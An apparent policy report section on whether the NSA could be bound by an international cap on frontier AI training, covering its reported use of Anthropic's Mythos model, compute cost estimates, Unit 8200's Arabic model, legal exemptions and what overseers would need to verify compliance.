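A state that agrees to a limit also has to make its own agencies keep it. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) may be the hardest to bind. The NSA collects signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign networks. It also protects the codes and computers the US government uses for secret work.

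The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. He answers to the defense secretary and, on intelligence matters, to the Director of National Intelligence. House and Senate committees oversee the agency's work and spending, and a secret court supervises some of its surveillance.

The agency's officials may want different things from the president who signed the limit, because they get the blame for an attack they failed to foresee while the president gets the credit for an agreement. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, by Gordon Goldstein, quotes Anthropic as writing in June that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" when others pause. In the worked example of the compliance condition, the state valued mutual restraint at 10, faced a penalty of 40 and would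 keep the limit only if the chance of detection was at least 45%. If the officials valued restraint at only 2 and bore only 10 of the penalty, that chance would have to be at least 76%.

An agency could exceed a limit because the president had secretly ordered it to, because its work was exempt, or without the president knowing. Congress might stop an agency that was hiding the work from the president. If the president had ordered the work, foreign inspectors or a whistleblower would probably have to expose it. If the work was exempt, it would not breach the agreement, so nobody would have grounds to complain.

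### The NSA and Anthropic's models in 2026

The public record for 2026 shows that the NSA got its best-known AI model from Anthropic while the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, was trying to shut the company out. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

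In April two unnamed sources said that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with it, but noted that other organisations with access mostly searched their own systems for flaws. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to its report *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). The agency began with its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

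The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using the model, according to unnamed officials quoted in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. If so, the agency was using an exception, not defying the president. The officials also described a nearly complete classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data and leave out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". A White House spokesman dismissed the reporting as selectively sourced.

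In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. One unnamed person said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA had used the model in a live operation or whether the engineers had helped with one. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

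Days later, the government's export order led Anthropic to shut off its newest models. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of them thought the agency might still have earlier versions.

The best on-the-record evidence is from August, when the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". He would not name the models the agency already used. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) also cites a New York Times report in which current and former officials described NSA experiments with Mythos. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Looking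 for weaknesses in foreign networks is preparation for attacks, but it does not prove that any took place.

A California judge ruled for Anthropic on the wider federal restrictions in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. After the appeals court ruling, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it may not have stopped, because The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the NSA's supply of Mythos as exempt from the original ban.

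Several outlets have reported that the NSA had access to Mythos, and Kosiba's remarks are consistent with those reports. There is much weaker evidence that the agency has used the model to attack anyone.

### Whether the NSA would train its own frontier model

Current US policy would let the agency try. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to use commercial or open-source AI where they can. They may "develop AI technologies internally" if a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing centres to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". It sets no upper limit on what the agencies may build.

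The agencies may soon have enough chips. The officials in the Times report said the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for the spy agencies and was moving another $800 million from other programmes to get computing capacity sooner. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. The table applies Epoch AI's typical data-centre cost to both sums and assumes the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

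| Spending | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | 18,000 | 38 hours | 5 months |
| $9 billion | 205,000 | 3.4 hours | 14 days |

Secure sites cost more than ordinary ones, so the true number of chips would be lower. A developer also has to pay for experiments, and OpenAI spent about nine times as much on those as on its final runs. At that ratio, developing a 10^26 FLOP model would occupy all 205,000 chips for nearly five months. The agencies want the chips to run models on secret intelligence, and they would have to give up most of that work during those months.

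The same report is also evidence against a secret frontier programme existing now. The agencies' classified networks had too few of Nvidia's latest chips even to run the newest versions of ChatGPT. A closely held programme may have had chips that these officials didn't know about, but it would be odd for an agency with a large hidden cluster to run short in this way. The NSA's best-known data centre, in Utah, has a capacity of about 65 megawatts. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the site could power roughly 45,000 of them if the agency removed everything else and rebuilt the cooling.

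The NSA may find it harder to staff a very large training run than to fund one. It employs many mathematicians and some of the world's best hackers, but few people anywhere have managed such a run, and AI companies pay them far more than a government can. The June memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to set up a reserve of outside AI experts. Anthropic's engineers reportedly had to help the NSA use a finished model, which suggests that the agency was some way from being able to build one.

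Getting a model from a company is much easier. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. The agency's overseers also want it to have early access. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to go without this access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

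If a company refused, the president might try to compel it. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise defence contracts, and in February Hegseth reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic. No court has decided whether the act could force a company to hand over a model's weights or train a new model. For a government willing to go that far, compelling a company would still be quicker than starting its own laboratory.

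Being able to buy models also makes cheating less attractive. Suppose bought models already gave the officials in the earlier example 35 of the 60 they hoped to gain. The chance of detection needed to deter them would fall from 76% to 51%. So an agency is more likely to build its own model if the companies refuse to supply it or if a limit stops them from making better models.

### Unit 8200 and training on secret data

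An intelligence agency has already built a language model after a company turned it down. In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had trained one on intercepted Arabic communications, largely between Palestinians in the occupied territories. OpenAI had refused to let the unit run its model on a closed military network. The unit then got help from reservists who worked for large American technology companies. The reports relied mainly on unnamed sources, but a former military technologist had described the project at a public conference the year before.

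The unit needed a model that understood spoken Arabic dialects, which are scarce in the written text that companies use. It collected about 100 billion words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the words made 200 billion tokens and the model had 70 billion parameters, which is a guess, then

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

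That is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, but the draft would still require approval and monitoring for a run of this size. If the cap were set at today's frontier, nobody would have to report it. The case is good evidence that an agency will train a specialised model when it has unusual data and no supplier, but poor evidence that one would attempt a frontier model, which needs about a thousand times as much computing.

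The United States seems to want its companies to do this kind of work. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. By September officials described early use of "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The June memorandum also orders agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models for common missions.

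Secret data probably adds more to a model's usefulness in espionage than to its general ability. Intercepts could teach a model how a foreign ministry writes or how a particular network works, but they can't replace the computing and practice tasks that produce better reasoning. Unlike a company, an agency may also have to keep separate models for different secret programmes, because a model trained on several might reveal one of them to an analyst cleared only for another.

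### How a limit can miss an agency

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, no matter who makes them. The exemption covers a system that a private contractor builds only for a spy agency, but not one that also has civilian uses. The Act's extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would not apply to an agency's own model either, because they apply to developers that put a model on the European market.

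The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence altogether. A state also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though those activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. The United States and Israel both signed on the first day, and neither had to change anything at the NSA or Unit 8200 to comply.

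Neither text limits how capable an AI system may be, so a cap on development would not necessarily have the same gap. Arms treaties are a better comparison because they exist to restrict armies. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military sites and lets inspectors ask to enter any location, although the host may hide unrelated secrets. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to put the convention into effect allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A government can therefore accept a treaty that has no national security exemption and then add one in its own law.

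American proposals of 2026 leave agencies such as the NSA free even without a national-security exemption, because they deal only with companies. This is true of the White House accord, Amodei's principles, Altman and Brockman's plan, and the June executive order, which also rules out any compulsory licence.

Intelligence officials also have a large say in future AI policy, because the Director of National Intelligence chairs Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under its charter, the force is to consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, warns that American AI policy is drifting towards the intelligence agencies and wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside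 bodies to share control.

### What a limit on companies would do to the NSA

A limit that applied only to companies would still restrict an agency that relies on them. How much it restricted the agency would depend on how the agency got its models.

| How the agency gets a model | What it needs | Effect of a limit on American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through a company's own service | A contract | It gets nothing above the limit |
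| As a copy on government machines | A contract and a secure data centre | It keeps the copy but gets no better one |
| By training a copy further | Chips, data and skilled staff | It can go on improving the copy |
| By downloading an open-weight model | Chips to run it | None, if foreign developers are free to continue |
| By training its own from the start | Billions of dollars a year and a large research staff | None |

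The Trump administration is moving agencies away from the first row. Under the June memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. A company could promise this by contract, but keeping a copy of the system on the government's own machines would be safer. Cyber Command is also reducing its dependence by building systems that can switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that this could include a Chinese open-source model (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

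Agencies would also care whether a limit applied to development or only to release. If companies could build stronger models but not release them, the NSA might get to use one while the people defending its targets had nothing as good. The White House has already blocked a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly for fear that the extra users would leave the government with less computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A limit on development would take away the NSA's advantage, so an intelligence agency has reason to support slower releases and oppose slower research.

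To bind an agency as firmly as a company, a law would have to cover any large training run on American territory or by an American organization, whoever paid for it. It would also have to count further training of a copied model towards the limit, or the agency could copy a permitted model and keep training it past the limit.

### The CIA's shellfish toxin and the NSA's telephone records

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins three months later. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a small stock of poison made from shellfish, and its director, Richard Helms, later testified that he had told his staff to get rid of it. Instead, officers moved about 11 grams, enough to kill thousands of people, into a storeroom in Washington. It stayed there until another employee found it in 1975, when the agency was searching its records for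 past abuses.

Nathan Gordon, the chemist who kept the toxin, told a Senate committee that he had never received a written order to destroy it. He had read Nixon's decision as applying to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, and he thought the toxin too valuable and too hard to replace. So the agency broke the president's policy for five years because a few middle-ranking officers acted on a narrow reading of an unclear order, without any plot at the top.

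A secret frontier programme would need billions of dollars, and requests on that scale pass through the White House and Congress. Keeping a copy of a finished model would be much more like keeping the toxin. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a limit required agencies to delete certain models, a few people could keep one for the reasons Gordon gave, though they would still need a fair number of chips to run it.

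The NSA's own history is somewhat more encouraging. After a Senate inquiry in the 1970s revealed that it had been reading Americans' telegrams for decades, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the secret court. In 2011 that court ruled that part of the NSA's collection of internet traffic was unconstitutional, and the agency changed its rules and deleted data. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a foreign target, after telling the court that its analysts were breaking the rules on searches.

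The best-known change concerned telephone records. The NSA had collected details of most Americans' calls for years, with the secret court's approval from 2006. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden made it public, and the NSA shut it down on the date the law required. However, a government review board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, so the agency was not giving up much.

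These cases suggest that the NSA generally obeys a clear legal prohibition once a court or Congress has imposed it. They also show that the agency can do something legally doubtful for a long time before then, especially under a secret interpretation of the law. In the 2011 and 2017 cases, the judges acted on what the government itself had told them, but an agency that wanted to hide a training run would not volunteer the logs.

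### What overseers would need to see

Congress can't yet be sure of getting even basic facts about classified AI. In June Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the model had been part of an authorised security test, according to Defense One. Either way, a senior overseer was relying on a conversation about the test when he should have been able to check the written results.

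The public is also getting less information. The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's AI contracts (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that the government's civilian testing centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The NSA helps run a classified test of models that it also wants to use. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complains that developers cannot see or contest the test (Breaking Defense, 2026).

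The June memorandum also cancelled President Biden's rules for AI in national security, which required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year. It orders a replacement with reporting requirements, as well as a classified annex. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the new text of paying lip service to civil liberties. Lists of uses would not reveal AI training, and that gap matters more for a shared limit.

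Overseers who wanted to confirm that an agency was keeping a limit would need to see at least:

- the number of AI chips at every classified site, including those that cloud companies run for the agencies
- logs of what the chips did, with the compute used in each training run
- every copy of a company's model that an agency holds, and what further training it has had
- money moved from other programmes to buy computing
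- the classified annex and any legal opinion on whether the limit applies to the agency.

They would also need cleared technical staff to check the logs. An $800 million cluster can do about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a month. Under a cap of 10^24, staff would have to account for roughly 95% of that work to rule out a forbidden run. Under a cap of 10^26, a month's work could not break the limit, so staff could look for runs that lasted several months.

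None of this would reassure Beijing, which has no reason to trust a closed session of the US Senate, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese equivalent. A treaty could partly solve this by limiting the number of chips at sites that foreign inspectors may not enter. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, an agency would need almost eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, though only 29 days for one of 10^24. Data centres for classified work are physically separate from commercial ones, so such a rule would be easier to write. But American agencies have asked for enough money to buy about 200 times as many chips as those 1,000, and they want them for work that the limit might not forbid.
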